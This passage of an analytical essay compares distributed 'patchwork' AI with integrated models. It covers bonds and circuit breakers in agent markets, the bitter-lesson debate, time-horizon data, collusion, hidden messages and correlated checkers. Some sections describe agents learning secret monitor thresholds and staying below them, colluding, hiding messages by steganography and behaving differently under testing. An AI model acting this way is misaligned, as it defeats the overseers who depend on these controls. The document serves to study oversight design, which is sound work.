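A fee like this works for frequent, measurable harms. For a rare disaster, there may be no record from which to calculate the fee, so the proposal adds controls that don't depend on pricing the harm. Circuit breakers slow or stop trading when an indicator passes a threshold. The indicator might be a jump in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of computing power. The response can be mild, such as higher charges or fewer permitted requests for the fastest agents, or it can pause all non-essential activity until someone has classified and contained the problem.

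A capable agent could learn where the threshold is and stay just below it. The proposed solution is to change the thresholds and keep them secret, much as a tax authority doesn't disclose what triggers an audit.

Capability caps apply the same idea to what agents can do. If an agent suddenly creates many new agents, or its success rate on test problems jumps, the market quarantines it and limits its resources. In an emergency, operators could switch off whole classes of tools, starting with those that let agents modify themselves.

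A cap on each agent would miss the case that motivates the proposal, where a group has dangerous abilities that its individual members lack. Overseers would therefore also try to measure the capability of the whole system by mapping which agents work together and looking for an "intelligence core", the proposal's term for a cluster that is becoming tightly connected while it gathers resources and solves harder problems.

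It is unclear how well this would work. Researchers developed the existing cluster-finding methods for human social networks, where people rarely copy themselves or act through disposable proxies. Privacy also makes clusters harder to find. In the September paper, Tomašev and colleagues recommend cryptographic proofs that stop observers from linking an agent's dealings over time, but overseers looking for an intelligence core would need to link them.

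### How large a bond has to be

The logic of a bond fits in one line of algebra. Let $g$ be what an owner gains from a violation, $p$ the probability that overseers catch it, and $B$ the bond. If the owner keeps the gain either way, the average profit from cheating is $g - pB$. An owner who cares only about money will therefore behave if

$$pB > g, \quad\text{or}\quad B > \frac{g}{p}.$$

Suppose a violation gains an agent $100. If overseers catch it 20% of the time, the bond must exceed $500 to deter it, and if they catch it only 2% of the time, the bond must exceed $5,000. Markets with poor detection therefore need much larger bonds.

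There is now some evidence on what $p$ might be. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a working escrow system at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. The company providing an agent deposits a reserve and registers a promise that a program can check, for example that the agent will email only people on a list. The system logs the agent's actions. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and posts a small bond, which discourages baseless claims. An independent verifier then runs the check on the log. If the promise was broken, the user receives a fixed payment from the reserve.

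They tested the checks on recorded runs from three sets of agent tasks and detected a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. At that rate, the bond for a 100-dollar violation would be about 157 dollars. Detection varied widely by type of violation. When attackers had planted instructions to send money or data somewhere specific, the checks caught more than 90% of the successful attacks. When customer-service agents broke company policy, the checks caught only 16% to 19% of the violations, mainly because facts such as the customer's consent appeared only in conversation. At 16%, the bond would rise to about 625 dollars. After the team changed the software to record these facts as structured data, detection on those tasks rose to around 60%, and the overall rate rose to 79.8%.

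The true $p$ would be lower than these figures, because the user has to notice the problem first. If users noticed half of all violations, a 63.6% detection rate would give a $p$ of 31.8%. Hua and colleagues also assume that the provider installs the logging software faithfully, and they check only rules that need no interpretation.

The system sometimes flagged innocent runs as well. This happened in about 7% of the runs without a violation, for instance when an agent emailed hotel details to an address the user had typed in conversation but never added to the approved list. If every false alarm costs an honest owner the bond, and $q$ is the rate of false alarms, the condition becomes

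$$(p - q)B > g.$$

With $p$ at 20% and $q$ at 7%, the bond for the same violation has to exceed about 770 dollars instead of 500. With $p$ at 2%, no bond works, however large, because honest owners would lose their money more often than dishonest ones. This calculation combines rates from different settings and ignores appeals, so it only shows the direction of the effect.

Large bonds also tie up money. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models agent markets without persistent identity, including the fee an agent earns and the cost of locking up its bond. It analyzes cases where honest work stays profitable, but warns that a large enough bond could make honest work unprofitable and defeat its own purpose. Suppose a job pays $40 and locking up the bond for the duration costs the owner 1% of its value. Locking up a $500 bond costs $5 and leaves the owner $35. Locking up a $5,000 bond costs $50, so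 an honest owner loses $10 on every job and leaves the market.

*AgentCity* (2026) proposes a self-governing agent economy in which the stake for a high-risk task is about 3.76 times the value at risk, or $376,259 in one example. Honest agents get their stake back, but only agents with cheap access to capital could afford to take part. The paper suggests that small operators pool their money and share any losses. This would let more of them take part, but a member whose agent misbehaved would pay only part of the penalty, so the pool would have to police its members.

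### When the harm is larger than the owner

The bond formula includes the owner's gain but not the harm to others, so a bond large enough to discourage fraud can still be far too small to compensate the victims of an accident. Accidents also need a different calculation, because the owner gains from skipping precautions, not from the harm itself.

Suppose a safety check costs 50,000 dollars and removes a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would do 10 billion dollars of damage. On average the check prevents a million dollars of harm, so it is worth buying. But an owner who has posted a bond of one million dollars and has no other assets can't lose more than the bond. For this owner, the check removes a one-in-10,000 chance of losing a million dollars, which is worth only 100 dollars, so the owner skips it.

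Insurance helps up to a point. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) compares agent markets to construction, where a contractor buys a performance bond and an outside company pays if the project fails. The proposed version for agents holds the fee in escrow, requires the provider to post collateral before handling a customer's money, and lets the customer buy additional cover. An insurer can pay more than a small owner can, and has a reason to demand the safety check before agreeing to provide cover. But insurers have limited funds too, and they would struggle to set a premium for an event that has never happened. Current practice is also far from full liability. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

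Even unlimited insurance would be useless against the worst outcomes, such as humans permanently losing control, because nobody would be in a position to collect. An AI system trying to gain control would also have no reason to care about losing its owner's deposit. Against these risks, the proposal depends on its boundaries, caps and off switches, which are ordinary controls inside a market. The incentives are most convincing for frequent harms that owners or insurers can afford to cover. They may still reduce large risks indirectly if they lead owners to keep good records and maintain the controls.

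### Leakage and overwhelmed reviewers

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses, including what they call the leakage problem. An agent market is valuable because it affects the outside world, but every channel it uses to do so could also let something dangerous out. A completely sealed market would avoid this risk, but it couldn't do useful work such as migrating a hospital's records.

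Their answer is to experiment with several kinds of market, starting with narrow uses that are easy to control, and learn which designs work. The pilots suggested in the September paper include a university campus's energy grid and a city's delivery fleet. This seems sensible, and it would produce evidence that nobody has yet. It wouldn't settle whether the designs would work for much more capable agents, though, because a boundary that contains today's delivery planners hasn't been tested against an agent that is seriously trying to cross it.

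The boundary also depends on people approving consequential actions. The authors concede that a very capable system might manipulate them or produce more requests than they could handle. If a market has a million outgoing actions a day and software refers 1% of them to humans, people must review 10,000 cases. A reviewer who can examine 100 cases properly in a day would need 99 colleagues. If trading grows tenfold, the market needs 1,000 reviewers, or each case gets a tenth of the attention. Competition pushes toward less attention per case, because waiting for people slows a market down.

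They propose dealing with this in tiers. AI overseers would watch everything and enforce simple rules. Other automated systems would freeze suspicious transactions and collect evidence, and people would see only the most serious or unusual cases. In their later work on delegation, Tomašev and colleagues borrow from management research the idea of a "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise well. They think researchers need to find the equivalent number for agents, which would vary with the difficulty and importance of the work.

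With tiers, fewer cases reach people, but the AI overseers decide which ones. If an overseer mistakes a dangerous action for a routine one, no human sees it. The paper suggests that weaker AI systems might be able to supervise stronger ones, but says this needs more research as the stronger systems, or groups of them, approach general intelligence.

### Undercut on price

Safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent may cost more than a careless one. If buyers can't tell the two apart, they will choose the cheaper one, and careful agents will gradually disappear. Economists call this adverse selection. Tomašev and colleagues want the market to certify safe agents so that they can charge more. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because it isn't always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

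*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a related scheme in which an agent's audited robustness determines how large a budget it can control. Each agent's audit history is public, so an agent that loses its rating also loses access to larger contracts. A careful agent would therefore gain access to larger contracts as well as a good rating, although the paper leaves the details of enforcement for later work.

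A certificate solves the problem only when the buyer would bear the harm. Suppose a careless agent charges 10 dollars and causes an average of 5 dollars of harm per job, while a certified agent charges 12 dollars. A buyer who bears the harm should pay the extra 2 dollars. If the harm falls on strangers, the buyer can believe the certificate completely and still choose the careless agent. A 5-dollar fee would change that decision by raising the careless agent's price to 15 dollars, and a rule excluding uncertified agents would change it too. But either measure works only inside the market's boundary. The careless agent's owner can still offer the 10-dollar price elsewhere, so the collective action problem over permeability recurs as a problem about price.

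### Who controls the market

To run all these mechanisms, someone must keep the directory of identities, hold the bonds, appoint the judges and decide when to halt trading. Whoever gained control of these functions could expel competitors, excuse friends or turn off the safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues consider this a critical vulnerability that powerful human interests or the patchwork AGI itself could exploit.

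They would divide oversight among several independent bodies and prevent any owner or group of agents from accumulating too much computing power. They also call for "robust socio-technical solutions" to keep those in charge accountable and incorruptible, which mostly restates the problem. This problem matters to the case for distributed AI because part of the appeal of many agents is that they have no single point of failure, and the safeguards reintroduce one.

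*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes putting the market's rules and penalties in a public "governance graph", separate from the agents' code, and logging every sanction. This could make abuse easier to detect, because a regulator could check whether the operator had applied the rules evenly without access to any company's model. But Tomašev and colleagues want to withhold the details of monitoring from the agents so that they can't learn to avoid it, and agents can read anything the public can. The market could show the secret rules to a few trusted auditors, but anyone who wanted to control the market would then have a reason to capture the auditors as well.

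## The case that integrated systems will displace modular ones

Legible parts and well-policed markets can reduce risk only while people keep using them, and many researchers doubt that people will. They think a system made of separate, understandable parts may well be safer than an integrated one, and may even arrive first, but that developers will abandon it once they can train a single system that works better. Advocates of the modular design would then have gained some time at most.

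### The bitter lesson

The best-known version of this argument is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which isn't about safety. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power end up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge.

The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did more computation. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, and later replaced them with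 neural networks.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers work as if the available computing power were fixed. That is roughly true over a single project, so building in knowledge improves results. Over a longer period, computing gets much cheaper. General methods improve as they use more of it, while the hand-built knowledge stops helping and makes the system harder to scale up.

Write $H(C)$ for the performance of a design with hand-built structure when it has computing power $C$, and $G(C)$ for the performance of a general method. Sutton's claim is roughly that there is some level $C^*$ such that

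$$G(C) > H(C) \quad \text{whenever } C > C^*.$$

Suppose the hand-built structure improves performance as much as a sixteenfold increase in computing power would. If the computing power that developers can afford doubles every year, that advantage lasts four years.

An engineer who divides the work on a financial report into searching, parsing and calculating builds in her own idea of how analysts work. Raykar (2025), in a post on a software firm's blog, applies Sutton's lesson to designs like hers. He thinks some fixed workflows and roles were necessary when models were weaker, but now risk getting in the way of models that can reason well. He recommends letting the model find its own method in an environment that shows it the results of its actions.

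The chess example calls for some caution, though, because the 1997 program relied little on learning and nobody trained it end to end. Sutton objects to putting human knowledge into a system, which is different from objecting to separate components. His lesson is also a generalisation from history, and it gives no date for $C^*$. The date matters a lot to safety advocates because, if modular systems stay ahead until they are good enough to help with alignment research, promoting them might be worthwhile even though integrated systems eventually displace them.

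### Modular first, integrated later

In the online discussion of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah predicted that AI services would come first and that well-integrated systems would gradually replace them. He argued that, for any particular task, an opaque integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of services once it has enough computing power, data and capacity. Computer vision, language processing and robotics had all improved greatly when researchers moved from modular designs to end-to-end training. He also pointed out that people's intuitive understanding of one another still works much better than the explicit theories psychologists have spent a long time developing. However, he conceded that a structured system would cope better with situations unlike its training.

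Drexler replied by email that the apparent simplicity of an integrated agent is an illusion. Some mechanism has to combine the agent's skills, and hiding that mechanism in an opaque box doesn't explain it. The same mechanism could presumably combine services. He also expected few direct links between subjects like organic synthesis and ancient Greek, so he saw little to gain from putting them in one system. Shah suspected that such tasks only look separate because human minds are limited, but admitted he didn't know how to argue for this further.

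One commenter asked why services couldn't train each other. A language service might supply both an autocorrect tool and a translator, and each could send back its errors to improve the shared service. Shah agreed that there was no strict dichotomy, but he expected the representations passed between services to become less readable as training specialised them. It would also be harder to work out what information a given service lacked, which is one of the things Drexler wanted overseers to control. Joint training can therefore turn a modular system into an integrated one without anyone deciding to replace it.

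Ngo (2019) doubted that complex work divides neatly. To write *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, a sceptical commentary whose call for steering he later withdrew, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how to split that between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. He accepted that advanced AI might be modular inside, but he thought requiring people to specify the modules, or even to understand them, would be very uncompetitive, because people aren't clever enough to know which internal structures work best.

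Ngo also thought that competition would lead companies to combine separate AI systems into one. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy that one AI system proposes, or on how another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep her between them. Removing her leaves one system that decides and acts, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Even if a collection of services became superintelligent first, Ngo expected unified agents to overtake it eventually, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and work harder at improving themselves. He didn't trust global coordination to stop people from building such agents.

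### One model for many jobs

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who still agreed with much of Drexler's report, argued that it had failed to foresee foundation models, the general models that developers now adapt to many tasks. He had read the report as describing a future in which companies train a separate system from scratch for each task.

He illustrated the difference with invented prices. Suppose it costs $F$ to train a system from scratch for one task, while a general model costs $G$ to build and $a$ to adapt to each task. The costs of automating $n$ tasks are then

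$$nF \quad\text{and}\quad G + na.$$

In Barnett's example, training a separate model for one task costs 1 trillion dollars ($F$), training a general model costs 999 billion ($G$), and adapting the general model to each task costs 1 billion ($a$). For a single task, the two approaches cost the same. For a hundred tasks, separate training costs 100 trillion dollars and the general model about 1.1 trillion, so hardly anyone would choose separate training. Many jobs would also be automated at about the same time, because whoever had paid for the general model could extend it to almost any other job for very little.

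This argument differs from Sutton's in that a specialised system could be slightly better at all hundred tasks and still lose on price. Barnett expected the cost of building general models to concentrate the business in a few firms. He still saw a reason to specialise afterwards, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Companies might compress a model that only has to translate, but a model doing a chief executive's job might benefit from being as general as possible.

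The criticism weakens Drexler's economic argument more than his safety argument. Drexler had always allowed a service to have broad knowledge as long as its task was narrow, and Barnett presented foundation models as an update to the theory, not a refutation. But the criticism does remove one reason to expect modularity by default, because companies now start with a general system and have to do extra work to get a limited one.

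### Habryka's forecast

The same disagreement came up when Christiano defended language-model agents in 2023. He expected the bitter lesson to apply strongly to systems that developers optimise end to end, but he thought agents made of readable steps would stay important. He predicted growing gaps between what models could do in a snap judgement, by writing out their reasoning, and with tools. He also guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference.

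Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. He expected companies to train models in complicated, game-like environments until the models could plan over long periods, which he thought would greatly improve performance. More of the planning would then happen inside the model. He predicted that a model's written reasoning would become a less faithful guide to how it reached its answers, and that the code it wrote for parts of a problem would become less readable. He considered this one of the worst ways AI could develop for alignment.

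Habryka also doubted that elaborate scaffolding achieved much even then. He had been looking for a task where splitting the work into subprocesses beat a good prompt, but hadn't found a convincing one. Another commenter suggested Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its software gives a language model a written description of the game and has the model write code to act in it. Experiments that removed parts of the scaffolding one at a time had shown that those parts mattered.

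Habryka accepted the example but suspected that it had more to do with access than with design. Such scaffolds are fiddly to get working. He thought that if OpenAI wanted a model that played Minecraft, it would probably use reinforcement learning and then add a much simpler scaffold.

### Whether transparent designs can keep up

Defenders of transparency can point out that readable systems can use more computing power too. A scaffold can ask a model for a hundred plans instead of one, use other calls to criticise each plan, and choose the best. People can read every plan and criticism. The commenter who brought up Voyager added that training a model is expensive, whereas running an existing one many times on a single problem may be cheap enough to compete with a larger or better-trained model. But the commenter thought this advantage might mostly disappear at some level of capability, especially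 for problems that are hard to split up.

Developers can also require transparency and then search for the best design that satisfies the requirement. They don't have to choose the roles or the order of work by hand. An automated search could try thousands of arrangements and reject any that people can't follow, which would respect much of Sutton's advice. If $P(d)$ is the performance of a design $d$, $T(d)$ is its transparency and $t$ is the minimum that developers accept, then

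$$\max_{d:\,T(d)\ge t} P(d) \;\le\; \max_{d} P(d).$$

Dropping a requirement can't make the best available design worse, so the inequality never reverses. The gap between its two sides is how much competitiveness is lost by keeping the requirement, and only controlled comparisons of designs can show how large that gap is. The reply also depends on a good measure of transparency. Without one, an intensive search may favour the kind of design Cotton-Barratt feared, whose messages leave out what it is doing.

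In the discussion with his critics, Christiano suggested training models with what he calls process-based reinforcement learning, in which the reward for an action depends on an overseer's opinion of it and not on its consequences. The company that wants fewer customer complaints would reward its model for proposing clearer refund instructions because a reviewer considered that a good step, and the model would earn nothing extra if complaints then fell. It would therefore have less reason to look for strange ways to lower the number of complaints.

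Christiano thought this approach would compete better than training a model only to imitate people. But he also saw a good chance that it still wouldn't be competitive enough, and that developers would have to carefully add training based on outcomes. He also wanted to train later models on the answers from decomposed work, so his readable system is partly a way to train a less readable one.

### The record since 2023

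Developments in training have mostly supported Habryka's view. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that major gains in capability were coming from using more computing power for reinforcement learning, and that the leading companies were concentrating on expanding it. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum describes simulated environments where agents learn to get past pop-ups, login walls and broken links and to finish jobs that involve several applications. This resembles the game-like training Habryka had in mind and is hard to reconcile with Christiano's guess that end-to-end optimisation would matter only marginally.

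The record on legibility is more mixed. Models still write out long chains of reasoning, which helps them a great deal, as Christiano expected. But developers also use reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning, so visible steps and end-to-end training have become more important together. Neither man quite anticipated this. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, reported reduced monitorability, which somewhat supports Habryka's worry. His stronger prediction, that reasoning inside the model would replace written reasoning, doesn't seem to have come true yet.

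The growth in time horizons since Tomašev and colleagues made their case for a patchwork also favours integration. They cited a limit of three hours, while the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is 16 hours or more. That estimate is very uncertain, but The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and even the bottom of that range is nearly three times the three-hour limit.

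METR's choice of tasks makes this result more relevant to the case for integration. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as coherent pieces of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Ngo had argued that this kind of work would be hard to divide among services, and a single agent can now do much more of it. However, METR tests each model inside a scaffold, so the scores don't show how much of the performance comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

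Performance also varies widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. More recent evidence suggests that the long horizons overstate what models can do at work. A November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete inside those companies are far shorter than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. The same month, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test covering fields such as law, finance, biology and chip design. The best model scored 12% on the test, partly because it was built to be very hard.

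METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, models kept improving quickly but were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

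Integration's advantage may depend on how easily results can be checked. Reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses what to study next. If end-to-end training needs results that are easy to score, hand-built structure and human review might survive longer in work that doesn't produce them. But a single model's poor judgement doesn't show that a team of agents would do better, particularly if the same model fills every role.

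### Thirty thousand agents

However, integration hasn't produced one giant AI system working on one giant task. Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before an agent carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000.

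Presumably most of these agents run on versions of Claude. Commenters on Barnett's essay argued in 2023 about how to classify such an arrangement. Barnett had credited Drexler with predicting millions of AI systems instead of one huge system acting as a unified entity. One commenter objected that this was only trivially true, because everyone had expected AI systems to be copied. He said the copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and nearly the same values, so he saw no reason to expect factions among them and thought they would act together if they ever tried to take over the world.

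Barnett answered that GPT-4 was a bounded service that didn't coordinate with other instances of itself to pursue long-term goals, and that its values depended partly on its prompt. He thought a very general model could also support a modular economy, just as human assistants are generally capable people who do particular jobs. The commenter then said he would change his mind if there were millions of differently trained versions of the biggest models, owned by different companies, since that would somewhat resemble Drexler's forecast.

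The agents on Anthropic's platform don't meet that test, since one company runs them all. But Drexler may not have meant to predict many owners. Another commenter remembered him saying he could easily imagine the whole system of services on one floor of DeepMind's building.

Drexler's picture of services that help to build their successors does fit the way AI now contributes to its own development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (November 2026) covered a METR review which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, the review also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. The review was heavily redacted, so outsiders can't easily check either finding.

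The people who predicted integration were closer to right about how developers create capability, though. Companies train a few general models, increasingly by rewarding results, and then run many copies of them. Christiano's case for weaker models in better scaffolding doesn't cover thousands of copies of one of the strongest models available. The number of agents is also weak evidence of how much they depend on each other, since thirty thousand agents could work together as one large organisation or each work alone.

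The screening is probably the most encouraging part of the pattern. It puts a check between a decision and an action, which is one of the main attractions of a composed design. Anthropic can apply it without dividing the model into parts. The screening software catches only what it recognises, and the count of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones it missed. But its use suggests that developers will accept limits on what an agent may do more readily than limits on how they train it. Advocates who want more agents may therefore get them without campaigning, but getting the readable reasoning that made many agents attractive would still require changing the training.

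## The case that distribution hides risk

Some critics object to distributed AI as a goal, regardless of how hard it would be to achieve. They think many interacting agents could be as dangerous as a few powerful models, and that the danger would be harder to find. Steering toward distributed systems would then replace a concentrated risk with a systemic one, meaning harm that arises from interactions among agents and that nobody can find by testing each agent alone.

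Most of the research behind this objection recommends preparation but does not oppose distributed AI. To use its findings against steering development toward distributed systems, a critic must also argue that these systems would be harder to inspect than integrated systems of equal ability, and that this matters more than the dangers of concentration.

### What people can see when AI is concentrated

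When one model performs most of the tasks, evaluators know what to test and when. Outsiders can look for dangerous abilities after the developer finishes training the model and before it is released. If a test finds one, a single company can delay the release or retrain the model. Very few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a regulator can list all of those companies and send each one questions.

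Some laws depend on this arrangement. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has unusually powerful capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. (The Act also calls these risks "systemic", but it means risks from a powerful model's capabilities, which is nearly the opposite of the sense used here.) Illinois's SB 315 also imposes duties on developers of large models.

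A network of small models could stay below a threshold like the one in the AI Act, because the threshold applies to each model separately. Suppose a thousand firms each train a specialist model with $10^{23}$ operations. Together they use $10^{26}$, ten times the threshold, but each model uses only a hundredth of it. Even if the specialists can jointly do what a frontier model does, the threshold would not require any of the firms to test the combination. Legislators could put that duty on orchestrators or marketplaces instead, though they would have to decide who is responsible for a network that nobody owns. For now the gap is probably smaller than the example suggests, because many agents run on general models from a few large companies, which are still subject to the duties.

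People may also have a model to test without knowing how to test it well. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 sets of safety tests and ran twelve models on four of them. If the tests measured a single quality called safety, they should rank the models in roughly the same order, but agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Some disagreement is natural because the four tests cover three different kinds of risk, but a developer could still choose the test that makes its model look good. *Institutional AI* adds that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. The critic of distribution is therefore comparing the danger from a single model, which people can examine only poorly, with the danger from a distributed system, which they may not know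 where to look for.

### What concentration costs

If one model schedules a country's surgeries, screens its bank payments and plans the maintenance of its power grid, a flaw in the model can affect all three on the same day. Anyone who steals the model gets all of its abilities. If training has given it aims of its own, there may be no other system capable enough to notice or resist. A network can lose one agent and keep working, provided the others don't have the same fault.

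Concentrated power is a separate problem, because it would remain even if the model worked perfectly. People who want to seize or abuse power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. A company or government whose AI system could do that work would need much less cooperation. Regulation is easier when there are only a few developers, but those developers also have the best chance of seizing or abusing power this way, and they may grow influential enough to weaken the regulation.

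Concentration also lets a developer decide how much outsiders see. The developer can use a model internally for months before release, so a test just before release would come too late to prevent anything that went wrong in those months.

Distribution helps with these problems only if the agents run on different models and have different owners.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures in groups of agents by what the agents are trying to do. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals do damage in pursuing them. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete or to check each other.

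Suppose two hospitals use agents to dispatch ambulances. Both agents have the goal of getting patients to hospital quickly, but they miscoordinate if each sends its last ambulance to the same crash, leaving none for a heart attack across town. They are in conflict if they keep ambulances idle so that the other hospital can't book them. If the agents of rival ambulance companies learn to keep their fees high, they are colluding at the hospitals' expense.

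A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. Easier communication would help the dispatchers, but it would also help ambulance companies that wanted to fix prices. A campaign for distributed AI would therefore have to specify who can talk to whom, and about what.

Hammond and colleagues also identify seven risk factors that make such failures more likely. Information asymmetries occur when one agent knows something that another needs, such as how many ambulances are really free. Network effects let a small error spread from agent to agent. Selection pressures arise because customers keep the agents that get results, which may favour pushy or deceptive agents even though nobody asked for them. Destabilising dynamics are feedback loops among agents that react to one another, as trading programs did in the flash crash. Commitment problems can cause agents to miss a deal that would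 help both sides because neither can make a believable promise.

The remaining two factors bear most directly on the claim that distribution hides risk. Emergent agency means that a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has. Multi-agent security covers attacks that exploit the connections between agents. Li and colleagues describe one in which an attacker takes over a single agent and uses it to send instructions to the others. Even if each of those agents has passed a test against hostile web pages, it may still trust a message from another agent.

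A list like this shows what could go wrong but gives little evidence of how often it will. It also applies to integrated systems more than critics of distribution may like. Unless one system replaces all the others, several powerful integrated systems will bargain and compete with each other, and their conflicts could be more destructive than those among weak agents. Companies with a strong general model, such as Anthropic, also run many copies of it, so choosing integrated AI reduces the number of different systems that interact but doesn't eliminate the interactions.

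### Safe agents in an unsafe group

*Institutional AI* makes the stronger claim that agents can each be aligned when tested alone and still move toward collusion when they interact repeatedly. It calls this "agentic alignment drift". It cites laboratory markets in which language-model agents divided up products or competed less without being told to.

A small example shows how this can happen without a badly behaved agent. Two shops each give an agent the same lawful instruction, which is to earn as much profit as possible over time. If both agents charge high prices, each shop makes 10 dollars a week. If both charge low prices, each makes 4. An agent that undercuts its rival makes 14 that week, but the rival then cuts its own price and both make 4 from then on. Over ten weeks, undercutting at once brings in

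$$14 + 9 \times 4 = 50,$$

while keeping the price high brings in 100. Each agent can work this out from the rival's past prices, without sending a message. Customers pay more, although neither agent has disobeyed its owner.

If an auditor tests one of these agents against a rival with fixed prices, the agent will undercut the rival and increase its owner's profit, as a competitive shop should. The collusion appears only when the other agent can respond. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict such hazards by testing single agents. That may be slightly too strong, since an agent that lies to win a contract when tested alone will presumably lie in a group too. But passing a solo test is poor evidence that a group of agents will be safe.

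Testing agents individually would miss the danger in this example, but a competition authority watching the market could see that prices had stayed high while costs fell. For harms that appear in shared records, the remedy may be to examine the group as well as its members, as advocates of regulated agent markets already recommend.

Hidden messages would be harder to deal with. *Institutional AI* warns that agents can use steganography, hiding messages in something ordinary such as the timing of an offer or the wording of a product description. If the parts of a composed system have a reason to hide something, people who read their messages may not learn what the parts are agreeing to do. An integrated model could also hide its reasoning from people, but it wouldn't need to invent a code to communicate with itself.

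### Three checkers with the same blind spot

One attraction of having many agents is that some can check the others. How much this helps depends on whether the checkers make different mistakes.

Suppose a company uses three agents to look for errors in its invoices, and each misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the share of errors that gets past all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

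or 0.1%. Of 10,000 errors, the company overlooks 10.

Now suppose that half of each agent's misses come from a shared cause. The three agents might run on the same model, which misreads dates in one format. All three then miss the same 5% of errors. Write $s$ for this share and $r$ for the chance that an agent misses any other error. Each agent still misses 10% overall, so

$$s + (1-s)r = 0.10.$$

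With $s = 0.05$, this makes $r$ about 0.053. The share that gets past all three is

$$s + (1-s)r^3 \approx 0.0501.$$

The three checkers miss 501 out of 10,000 errors, fifty times as many as the company expected. A single checker would have missed 1,000, so the two extra checkers only halve the number.

Adding more copies hardly helps. With ten, the company would still miss about 500 errors, because the formula can't fall below $s$. Replacing one of the original three with a checker that also misses 10%, but for unrelated reasons, helps much more, reducing the number to about 53.

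One half is only an illustration, and the true share of misses that the checkers have in common will vary with the task and the models. But there are reasons to expect it to be high. The economics that favour adapting one general model to many jobs also favour using the same model for the worker and its checkers. Models from different companies may share blind spots too, because their developers use similar data and methods. Attackers make the problem worse by looking for these shared weaknesses, so the errors that matter most may be the ones all the checkers miss.

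If an agent market uses one model for the agent, the AI judge that approves its work and the AI overseer that watches for fraud, a trick that fools the agent may also fool the other two.

Correlated failure removes much of the safety that extra agents appear to add, but it doesn't by itself make a distributed system worse than an integrated one. A single model that checks its own work has the same blind spot and no outside checker. The harm comes when people rely on the apparent safety. A company that thinks the system overlooks 10 errors may let it pay invoices without human review, when it would have kept the reviewer if it had known the number was 501.

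### A system with no launch date

When a developer announces a new model, people have an occasion to ask whether it is dangerous. With patchwork AGI, there might be no such occasion, because it could emerge when someone connects agents that are already in use.

Testing every possible connection isn't practical. In a market with 100 agents, the agents can form 3,921,225 different teams of four, the size of the team that produced the financial report. When one owner updates an agent, 156,849 of those teams change. These counts ignore the order in which the agents work and the instructions they receive, both of which can affect what a team can do.

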